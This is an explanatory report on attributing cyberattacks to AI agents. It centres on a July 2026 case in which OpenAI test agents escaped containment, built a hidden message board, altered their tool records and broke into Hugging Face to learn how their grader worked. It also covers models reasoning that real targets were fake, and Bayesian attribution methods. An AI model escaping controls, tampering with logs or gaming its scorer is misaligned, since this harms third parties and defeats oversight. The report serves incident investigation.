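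OpenAI found the Medicare record at least seven weeks after the run, so a 30-day retention limit would have erased it by then, and probably the earliest of Anthropic's records too. The companies still had these records because they came from internal runs, not customers' sessions. None of the three searches began with a call from a victim, so the searches don't show how quickly a provider would answer one. A caller with an exact time, a command and a stolen key would at least have let OpenAI search more narrowly than for bad behaviour in billions of runs.

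### How good the Hugging Face evidence was

The most detailed outside look at a provider's records followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI decided what they could examine. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning text, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board.

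The investigators did not have most of this at first. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample is useful for reconstructing the attack, but it would tend to leave out agents that used the board and then did something else. For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI searched for agents that had interacted with the main board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. METR substantially revised its findings as the data improved.

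To find out how much was still missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts they came from. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that they had captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

A sample of 100 messages is large enough for a broad estimate. If a tenth of all the messages had come from agents outside the dataset, the researchers would have had only about a 2% chance of finding fewer than five of those in the sample. But a sample that small would almost certainly miss one decisive message among more than 60,000. The data are therefore much better evidence of what most agents did than of whether something rare happened, such as a single instruction from an outsider.

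The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated the times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. The estimates were good enough to describe how the activity developed over several days, but it would be harder to use them to match a single command to an entry in a victim's log.

About 7% of the transcripts contained altered tool records. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the alterations the researchers found were easy to notice. The researchers could not rule out subtler ones. They also learned that OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. They thought agents were unlikely to have changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

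The evidence was as difficult to read as it was to collect. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Even if they had averaged only a million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 31 working years to read them all. The researchers had AI agents do most of the reading and spot-checked the results.

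One of those agents left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One, for example, did not make clear that a misleadingly labelled code change was malicious.

METR's analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. METR found no case in which they had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed. A different company's model might have been a useful check, although it could have made its own errors. The field has few established methods, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

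These weaknesses affect some conclusions more than others. The finding that about 1,200 agents used the board is fairly secure, because the researchers could count messages and trace them to transcripts. Their account of the agents' reasons relies more on examples that the AI analysts selected and summarised.

### Whether reasoning text shows motive

Reasoning text is tempting as evidence because it can read like a confession. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was not, partly because the systems displayed the year 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, but in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

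Anthropic concluded that it had seen no model pursuing a goal of its own, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure in training. The transcripts support that reading, but it is also the more favorable one for a company that sells the models. AISI was less sure about its own incident, most of which also involved Mythos 5. It called the evidence on whether the agent thought it was in a fictional test "a mixed picture". The two cases are not directly comparable, because Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, while AISI had deliberately provided it.

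Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced its actions. They cite research in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide its cheating. A provider that trained its models this way could end up with innocent-looking transcripts of harmful actions.

In the Hugging Face case, there was some reason to trust the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning, and METR found that the agents showed little interest in disguising theirs, even when they wanted to tamper with records of their actions. They wrote openly that the attack was outside their assigned task. According to Greenblatt, the most common reason they gave for joining it was to learn how the test would score them.

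Investigators can also compare what a model wrote with what it did next. Anthropic reports that its internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets as part of the exercise, then stopped after noticing that the machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unconnected with the test. Its written explanation is more believable because it stopped. Opus 4.7 also wrote that its target was real but continued, so its text is harder to interpret.

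To attribute an incident, the official needs to know the model's motive less than a person's. The model's reasoning text may mention an instruction, but investigators can find the instruction itself in the prompts and the material the agent read. If those records are complete and contain no request for harm, they are stronger evidence of autonomous AI action than anything the model wrote about itself.

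### Records that an agent or a company can't quietly change

All of this evidence is more useful if investigators can tell whether someone has altered it. After the AISI incident, Jungco's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* recommended tamper-resistant logs of agents' actions, tool use and changes of identity. The simplest precaution is to send each entry immediately to a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

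A provider can also link the entries by giving each one a short fingerprint, calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry then changes every later fingerprint. An outside body that holds the latest fingerprint can detect later changes to the entries without having seen any customer's prompts beforehand.

This would also help reduce distrust of the companies. Some commentators suspected that the 2026 incidents were stunts to show off powerful new models, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. An outside fingerprint could show that a company had not rewritten its log after the event, but not that the log was complete or accurate. Investigators need records from another source, such as the victim's server or a network monitor, to check that. AISI caught its agent through network traffic, which did not depend on anything the agent had written.

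Providers could make matching easier by giving each agent an identifier to present to the systems it contacts. The hospital's database would log the identifier beside the address, and the engineers would know at once which provider to call and which session to ask about. This would work best for agents whose operators have nothing to hide, because an attacker with an open-weight model would leave the identifier out or copy somebody else's. More than one agent can also use the same account. In AISI's tests, one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

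## From intrusion to attribution at Hugging Face, July 2026

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had a record of their commands and OpenAI had their transcripts. The two companies did not realise they were investigating the same event until a week after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face published a long account on 27 July and OpenAI published its own on 26 August. The accounts agree on most dates, but each company is still the main source for what its own staff knew. All times here are in Coordinated Universal Time.

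### Warning signs at OpenAI

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without direct internet access and with some safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full abilities. Agents could get software packages from an internal OpenAI server running a product called Artifactory. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents turned this server into a message board and then into a route to the internet.

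This started in training, two months before the intrusion. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed message board activity and some forbidden internet access.

On Saturday 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They had quickly and correctly identified the test responsible and roughly what its agents were doing, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents had gained administrator powers over the server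 the evening before, but responders apparently did not discover this until July.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it went down. An outage like this is easy to mistake for an ordinary fault, but while restoring the server on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account, along with added software that could run commands. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

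The diagnosis was partial. Responders had worked out how the agents got their administrator powers and had closed that route. They had also identified a message board eight days earlier, but this information apparently did not reach the leaders who needed it. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

Repairing the server also did not change the model. While the message board and the internet route existed, OpenAI had trained the internal research model that later did most of the damage. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt server. By 16:01 they had set up a new message board, writing their messages in folder names instead of in files.

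### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, according to the summary quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The first took place outside Hugging Face's own systems, at 02:28 on 9 July, when the agents were taking over a poorly secured application for testing code that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. They used the application as a base.

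On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset. At 04:38 the next morning, a malicious dataset made one of Hugging Face's production machines return internal settings, including credentials. The agents first ran their own commands on a production machine at 16:07, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on 13 July.

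Exactly when Hugging Face detected the attack is not entirely clear. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on about Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face itself said only "earlier this week" in its statement on Thursday 16 July. It also said it had improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had caused some delay.

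Hugging Face removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines, but some of the attack's decline may have come from tests finishing at OpenAI. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 recovered actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons its researchers could not determine.

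On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know which model was involved, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. It did not suggest the actual explanation, which was that a company's own model had attacked from inside that company's tests. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still referred to "the attacker's agents".

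Hugging Face correctly identified the operator as an AI agent because it could observe the operator's behaviour. It had seen many thousands of actions from a series of short-lived computing environments, with control channels that moved themselves between public web services. This was good evidence that an agent was carrying out the intrusion, but without the prompts Hugging Face could not tell whether anyone had asked the agent to do so.

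Finding the responsible organisation was harder because the trails led to other victims. The application on Modal belonged to one of Modal's customers. The agents stored stolen material in an account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, using credentials they had found in a public archive of leaked data. Some of the access tokens belonged to Hugging Face's users. An investigator who stopped at any of these would have identified a victim, like Karen, the 84-year-old in Lin's example, instead of the organisation responsible.

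After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face still had to correct its account of the other parties. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face clarified on 30 July that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test. An unknown third party had put the Modal-hosted application online and labelled it CyberGym, the name of a related benchmark.

### The forensic work that commercial models refused

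Hugging Face needed AI to read its logs quickly and first tried leading models from commercial providers. Investigators had to send these models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safety filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Investigators used it to reconstruct the timeline from more than 17,000 events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. They also deciphered most of the agents' encrypted material. Hugging Face estimated that this took hours instead of days. Because the model ran locally, the stolen credentials in the logs never went to another company.

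It is unclear how long the refusals delayed the analysis. They probably don't explain the whole week before attribution, since Hugging Face had finished much of this analysis by 16 July and still did not know whose agents had attacked it. But a delay at this stage matters because the same logs can contain clues to who was responsible.

The filters were also working as intended, since an attacker could make the same request and claim to be a victim. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an incident. That is harder for a hospital that lacks suitable hardware or staff who have run such a model. Providers could instead verify responders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack.

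### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, but the order of events is the same with either date.

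At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving accounts connected with Artifactory. Agents were breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure. By 14:43 they had stolen credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. At 17:37 responders began OpenAI's first emergency halt by stopping the ExploitGym runs. They still had no sign of a connection with Hugging Face, so they did not yet know about the most serious harm.

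Responders discovered the connection between the OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents during cleanup. They had traced a file from the attack on OpenAI's server to the Organization 1 account, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own incident. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account in its evidence.

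Matching credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because two intruders can steal the same ones, and the agents had found some of theirs in public. OpenAI writes only that, given the overlap, the two companies might have been investigating the same incident. The shared account was better evidence, although its credentials had also leaked. The server name is hardest to explain as coincidence, because an unconnected intruder would have had little reason to use a server inside OpenAI's research network. Someone could have planted the name to frame OpenAI, but OpenAI had also found the stolen credentials by following its own agents' activity.

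OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

Shutting everything down took longer than identifying the cause. On 20 July OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs and cut off research systems' access to Artifactory. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models and locked away the models' parameters. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. It then found another version from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. An official told that a model is off should probably ask how many copies the company has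 looked for.

### What could have shortened the search

OpenAI gives the date of the match but not the hour, so the table counts to noon on 20 July. Each interval may therefore be wrong by up to half a day. The table uses the time of the last recovered action as the time of containment.

| Starting point | Time to attribution | Observation that might have shortened it | Why people could have missed it then |
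|---|---|---|---|
| First recovered action, 9 July | About 11 days | Agents in the test had reached an outside website on 8 July | OpenAI had just repaired the server to prevent this |
| First production compromise, 11 July | About 9 days | Agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on the message board inside OpenAI 26 minutes later | Responders apparently did not know that a new board existed |
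| Containment, 13 July | About 7 days | Hugging Face's evidence contained the name of OpenAI's server | It was one detail among more than 17,000 events |
| Hugging Face's public statement, 16 July | About 4 days | OpenAI could have searched its own tests for contact with Hugging Face | The statement suggested an outside attacker |

All four observations look more obvious in hindsight. The second is the most striking, because conclusive evidence was on OpenAI's own server almost from the start. But to find it, somebody would have to have been reading the board or searching it for other companies' credentials. It is also unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the server name, or whether the name made its owner obvious.

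The fourth needs the least hindsight. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents in its cyber tests had taken over an internal server, and by 17 July it knew that an unidentified agent had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had also said that the agent appeared to use software built for security research. Someone who knew all of this might reasonably have checked OpenAI's own tests. But the staff who contacted Hugging Face may not have been those who repaired the server, and most companies that read about a break-in ask whether they are a victim.

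Attributing the intrusion earlier, on 17 July, would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, because the intrusion there had already ended. It might have protected OpenAI, because the ExploitGym runs continued until 19 July, when agents broke into OpenAI's cloud systems.

The 27 June alert helped to explain the attack, but it could have prevented it. Responders needed little hindsight to recognise it as a warning about containment, since they could see that agents were using a server to reach places they were not supposed to reach. But nobody could have predicted from a port sweep that agents would break into another company two weeks later. Stopping that run would also have done little good if OpenAI had started another one with the same model and the same weaknesses. OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

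Some evidence was also available outside both companies. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* presents a security firm's account of two public Hugging Face repositories that the agents used for storage. The firm's automatic monitoring found 544 files and retrieved 510 of them, all uploaded in less than nine hours on 11 and 12 July. They included the agents' tools and stolen files. Outsiders could have used the files to study the attack as it happened, although it is not clear that any of them would have pointed to OpenAI.

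### From one agent to about 700

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the reconstruction it published on 27 July, described the intruder as a single agent. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, because the agents shared tools and credentials and many of their actions came through the same outside application. A single agent could also have kept up the pace, since the recovered actions averaged one every 11 seconds even on the busiest day.

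OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, referred to a combination of models. The company revealed the message board at Black Hat on 5 August. On 26 August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face could not have counted the agents because it had no transcripts of the separate runs.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those that joined the attack were at most a few per cent of the total. Their number grew as techniques spread. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes METR's account of one agent designing the malicious dataset and hundreds using it within hours. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents then active on the board were taking part. The agents also developed a rough division of labour. METR estimates that one coordinator,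 which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

Responders had to stop the whole test and remove the message board because hundreds of agents were sharing methods, and agents in separate runs had already reproduced the break-in from what others had posted. If a single agent had been responsible, stopping its run would have ended the attack.

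The explanation of the agents' aim changed too. Hugging Face and OpenAI first said that the agents had wanted the test's solutions. Hugging Face had good reason to think so, because the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test and its solutions. METR found that by the time of the attack the agents could already generate the answers. Their main aim was to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR understands that OpenAI had not included any such check.

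OpenAI's report, published the same day as METR's, still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. Both motives may have been present, since requests for test material appeared on the board on 8 July. METR's explanation of the main motive seems more likely to be right, because it accounts for why agents that had the answers would continue. An investigator who inferred the motive only from the files the agents took would have missed that explanation.

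The difficulty of the test helps explain why the agents cheated. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to end up on the board.

### Criticism of OpenAI's account

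Much of the early criticism was that OpenAI disclosed too little. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Four days later, in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) was still waiting to learn how the agents had got out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's detailed reconstruction with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI was still investigating, which is a fair reason to publish slowly, but other companies running similar tests had to wait five weeks for most of the lessons.

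One sentence in the first statement was also misleading. After describing the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had detected that attack. Its later report makes clear that the alert was about OpenAI's own systems, and that staff connected it to the attack only after exchanging information with Hugging Face.

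When the full report came out, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focused on signals from May and June that OpenAI had missed or not acted on. Forlini criticized OpenAI for inadequate monitoring and for not publishing the prompt it gave the agents. The prompt matters for attribution because an instruction to break into Hugging Face, or to use any means available, would change who was responsible. A direct instruction is unlikely, since METR found transcripts in which agents wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task. But the wording could show how much freedom OpenAI had given the agents.

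The outside review by METR could not settle all of this. OpenAI limited its scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts METR read were from 7 July or later. The review also did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. The account of who knew about the June alert, and of how staff made the match on 20 July, therefore rests largely on OpenAI's word, though Hugging Face could have contradicted the account of the match. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It said this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stood by its conclusions.

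In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to calling the agents autonomous. He argued that this language draws some criticism away from OpenAI, even though people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, instead called the attack "almost entirely self-directed" and was struck that the agents had apparently chosen Hugging Face themselves.

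They are answering different questions. On the evidence so far, this was autonomous AI action, because nobody instructed or intended the harm to Hugging Face. But people at OpenAI set the task, removed the safeguards, and allowed the tests to continue after the June alert and resume after the July outage. Cools is right that calling the action autonomous should not excuse those decisions.

Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. One difference is that Morris deliberately released a program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents, though it did so poorly. Schneier also thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. The public did not know whose model it was until OpenAI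 came forward on 21 July, so little public evidence would have contradicted officials who suspected China before then.

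## Weighing the explanations under time pressure

By five o'clock in the hospital case, the model provider has not called back, and the official's superiors want to know what is going on. The engineers know that something is using the maintenance key from the customer's server, where it should never have been. Suppose they have also counted thousands of varied requests and seen sensible responses to unexpected errors within seconds. Nobody has seen an instruction to attack. Each of these facts fits more than one explanation, so the official needs a quick way to compare the explanations.

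### Comparing the explanations side by side

Intelligence analysts often use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer of the CIA developed the method and explained it in a chapter of the same name in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He thought that analysts usually start with the explanation they find most plausible, look for evidence that supports it, and stop when they find some. Much of that evidence would support other explanations equally well.

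ACH has eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with people from different backgrounds. In the hospital case these should include deception, such as a thief planting signs of an AI agent.
2. List the evidence and assumptions for and against each explanation. Ask what you would expect to see if it were true, and note anything missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
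4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish the explanations. Reword the explanations if necessary, and consider combining any that the evidence cannot separate.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove that explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few most important pieces of evidence were wrong, misleading or faked.
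7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the unlikely ones.
8. Say in advance which new observations would change the judgment.

A simple matrix for the activity on the maintenance account might look like this:

| Evidence | Ordinary fault | Human without AI | Human-directed AI | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing the update repaired the storage service | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
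| The key is in use on a customer's server | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Thousands of varied actions, with sensible responses within seconds | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Nobody has found an instruction to attack | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

Heuer compares evidence that fits every explanation to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness. The repaired storage service is evidence of this kind, because an update could have broken the service no matter who or what is using the account. The missing instruction also doesn't help yet, because nobody has been able to look at the agent's prompts.

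The matrix contains no evidence against either human-directed or autonomous AI, so the two explanations are tied. For now, the official can combine them and report that an AI agent is probably operating the account. Only the agent's instructions would show whether a human is directing it.

### Whether the method improves judgment

American law has required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques such as ACH since 2004, after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq. There was little evidence that these techniques worked. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) and *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) report the same experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, so they should not count as two independent tests.

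The researchers randomly chose half of the analysts to learn ACH in a half-day session and then use it. The others could use any method. Every analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common 12 traits were among its members. The probabilities calculated from those figures are 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%.

The analysts' estimates were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random guesses would have been wrong by about 33 points. In the ACH group, 36% of analysts picked the most likely tribe as their first choice, compared with 33% of the others.

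ACH helped analysts recognise which traits were useful but did not make their conclusions more accurate. Only 12% of the ACH group took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 52% of the others. Ignoring how common each explanation is would be a serious weakness during an incident, because ordinary faults are much more common than autonomous AI attacks. An analyst who made this mistake could treat a slightly odd log entry as good evidence of a rogue agent.

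The rule for choosing an explanation can also mislead. In the version the analysts learned, they rate each piece of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative ratings. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it. That explanation scores −2 and loses to one with almost no support and a single mild contradiction, which scores −1. Only five of the 25 trained analysts relied solely on inconsistent evidence, so most seem not to have followed this rule.

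The Federation of American Scientists (2006) drew attention to a study from 2000 in which Robert Folker, of the US Air Force, found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Mandel and colleagues expected defenders of ACH to object that real intelligence problems are much messier than the tribe task, and that ACH is meant to rank explanations rather than give exact probabilities. They replied that the ACH group's rankings were no better either, and that they saw no reason why a method that failed on an easy problem would help with a hard one.

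That reply is reasonable, but it overlooks a possible benefit of ACH, which is supposed to make people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. The experiment could not test this because it gave everyone all four tribes at the start. At Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators needed to consider that the intruder might come from another company's tests, and a list of possibilities could have helped them do so. Heuer also promised a sound process and a record of the reasoning, not a correct answer.

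Other experiments offer little support for ACH. Dhami and colleagues describe one with 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for one's existing beliefs, but only among people without experience of analysis. A later experiment on the version taught to Britain's intelligence agencies found no statistically significant reduction in that bias.

Mandel and colleagues got better results by adjusting the analysts' answers afterwards. Many analysts had given the four tribes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Correcting this and then averaging all 50 analysts' answers reduced the average error from 23 points to 9. Groups of only three analysts achieved most of the gain from averaging. Averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount, so much of the improvement came from extreme answers cancelling out. However, averaging improved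 the ranking of the tribes only when the answers came from real analysts. An official could use this method on the phone by asking three people to write down their probabilities separately before discussing them.

### Updating the odds

Heuer suggests an optional refinement, replacing "consistent" and "inconsistent" with a likelihood, the analyst's estimate of how probable the evidence would be if a given explanation were true. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to update each explanation's prior, its probability before considering the evidence. This means multiplying each prior by the matching likelihood, then dividing each result by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 100%. These become the priors for the next piece of evidence.

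All the numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at the evidence, the official thinks there is a 90% chance that an ordinary fault explains the unusual activity on the account. The official gives 6% to a human without AI, 3.5% to human-directed AI and 0.5% to autonomous AI.

The first piece of evidence is that someone or something appears to be using stolen credentials. The second is the thousands of rapid, varied actions. Later, the provider finds the same actions in one of its own test runs, which included no instruction to attack. In this version, the provider's test agents have taken over the customer's server, and the customer's own agent was not involved.

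| Step | Ordinary fault | Human without AI | Human-directed AI | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| Likelihood of stolen credentials in use | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.009 | 0.03 | 0.0175 | 0.0025 |
| **New probability** | **15%** | **51%** | **30%** | **4%** |
| Likelihood of thousands of rapid, varied actions | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
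| Running product | 0.00045 | 0.0006 | 0.0105 | 0.0015 |
| **New probability** | **3%** | **5%** | **80%** | **11%** |
| Likelihood of the provider's test record | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Running product | 0.00000045 | 0.0000006 | 0.000105 | 0.00075 |
| **New probability** | **0.05%** | **0.07%** | **12%** | **88%** |

After the first piece of evidence, for example, the four products add up to 0.059, and 0.009 divided by 0.059 is about 15%. The totals after the other two are 0.01305 and about 0.000856. The likelihoods in a row don't have to add up to 1, because each is the probability of the same evidence under a different explanation.

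Dividing one likelihood by another gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another. The rapid actions favour human-directed AI over a human without AI by 0.6 to 0.02, or 30 to 1. Neither the rapid actions nor the stolen credentials favour human-directed AI over autonomous AI, because each is equally likely under both explanations. Human-directed AI was 7 times as probable as autonomous AI before any evidence (0.035 to 0.005), so it is still 7 times as probable after thousands of actions. An official who reports "80% human-directed" at this point is mostly repeating an assumption about which kind of AI attack is more common.

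The provider's record has a likelihood ratio of 50 to 1 in favour of autonomous AI. This changes the odds from 7 to 1 against that explanation to 50 to 7, or about 7 to 1, in favour of it.

Nobody has good data for the priors. The public database of AI attacks, for instance, doesn't count faults. The official should therefore repeat the calculation with different priors:

| Priors | Human-directed AI before the provider replies | Autonomous AI before the provider replies | Autonomous AI afterwards |
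|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80% | 11% | 88% |
| Fault 0.99, all others a tenth as large | 60% | 9% | 87% |
| Human-directed and autonomous AI both 0.02 | 46% | 46% | 98% |
| Autonomous AI 0.0005, with the difference added to fault | 90% | 1% | 41% |

Once the provider has replied, the prior for a fault makes little difference, but the prior for autonomous AI matters a lot. Someone who initially thought autonomous AI ten times less likely would still slightly favour human-directed AI after seeing the same record.

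The likelihoods can be wrong too. The example gives only a 1% chance of finding such a record if a person directed the attack. But an employee might have given the instruction outside the test, or the transcript might have gaps, as many of OpenAI's did. If the chance were 10%, the final probability of autonomous AI would fall from 88% to 42%. Checking whether the provider's record is complete is therefore a better use of time than arguing about whether the prior for a fault was 90% or 95%.

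### When the evidence is not independent

Multiplying likelihoods works only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose the cloud company's database log and its network monitor both recorded the same thousands of actions. An analyst who counted them as two pieces of evidence would raise the probability that an AI agent was involved from 92% to 99.5% without having learned anything new. Five news reports that quote the same unnamed official can cause the same problem.

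A less obvious mistake is to treat two observations as independent when one makes the other more likely. In the example, an ordinary fault has a 5% chance of producing thousands of rapid, varied actions. But if a fault had put the maintenance key on the customer's server, the most likely user of the key might be a backup program, which could easily open thousands of different files and databases. If the rapid actions had a 50% chance in that situation, the probability of an ordinary fault after the first two pieces of evidence would be 26% instead of 3%. Before multiplying, the analyst should ask how likely the new evidence is if both the explanation and the earlier evidence are true.

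The same caution applies to the provider's reply. The provider relies on its own records both to match the commands to a test run and to show that the run contained no instruction. If it has identified the wrong run, neither finding is useful. The match between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's evidence in July 2026 was more convincing because each company had collected its own.

### Putting the judgment into words

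Heuer points out that "probably" could mean anything from 55% to 85%. Intelligence agencies use estimative language, a fixed set of words for probabilities, to reduce this confusion. The American standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), and Britain's agencies use a "probability yardstick".

| ICD 203 | Probability | UK yardstick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
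| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

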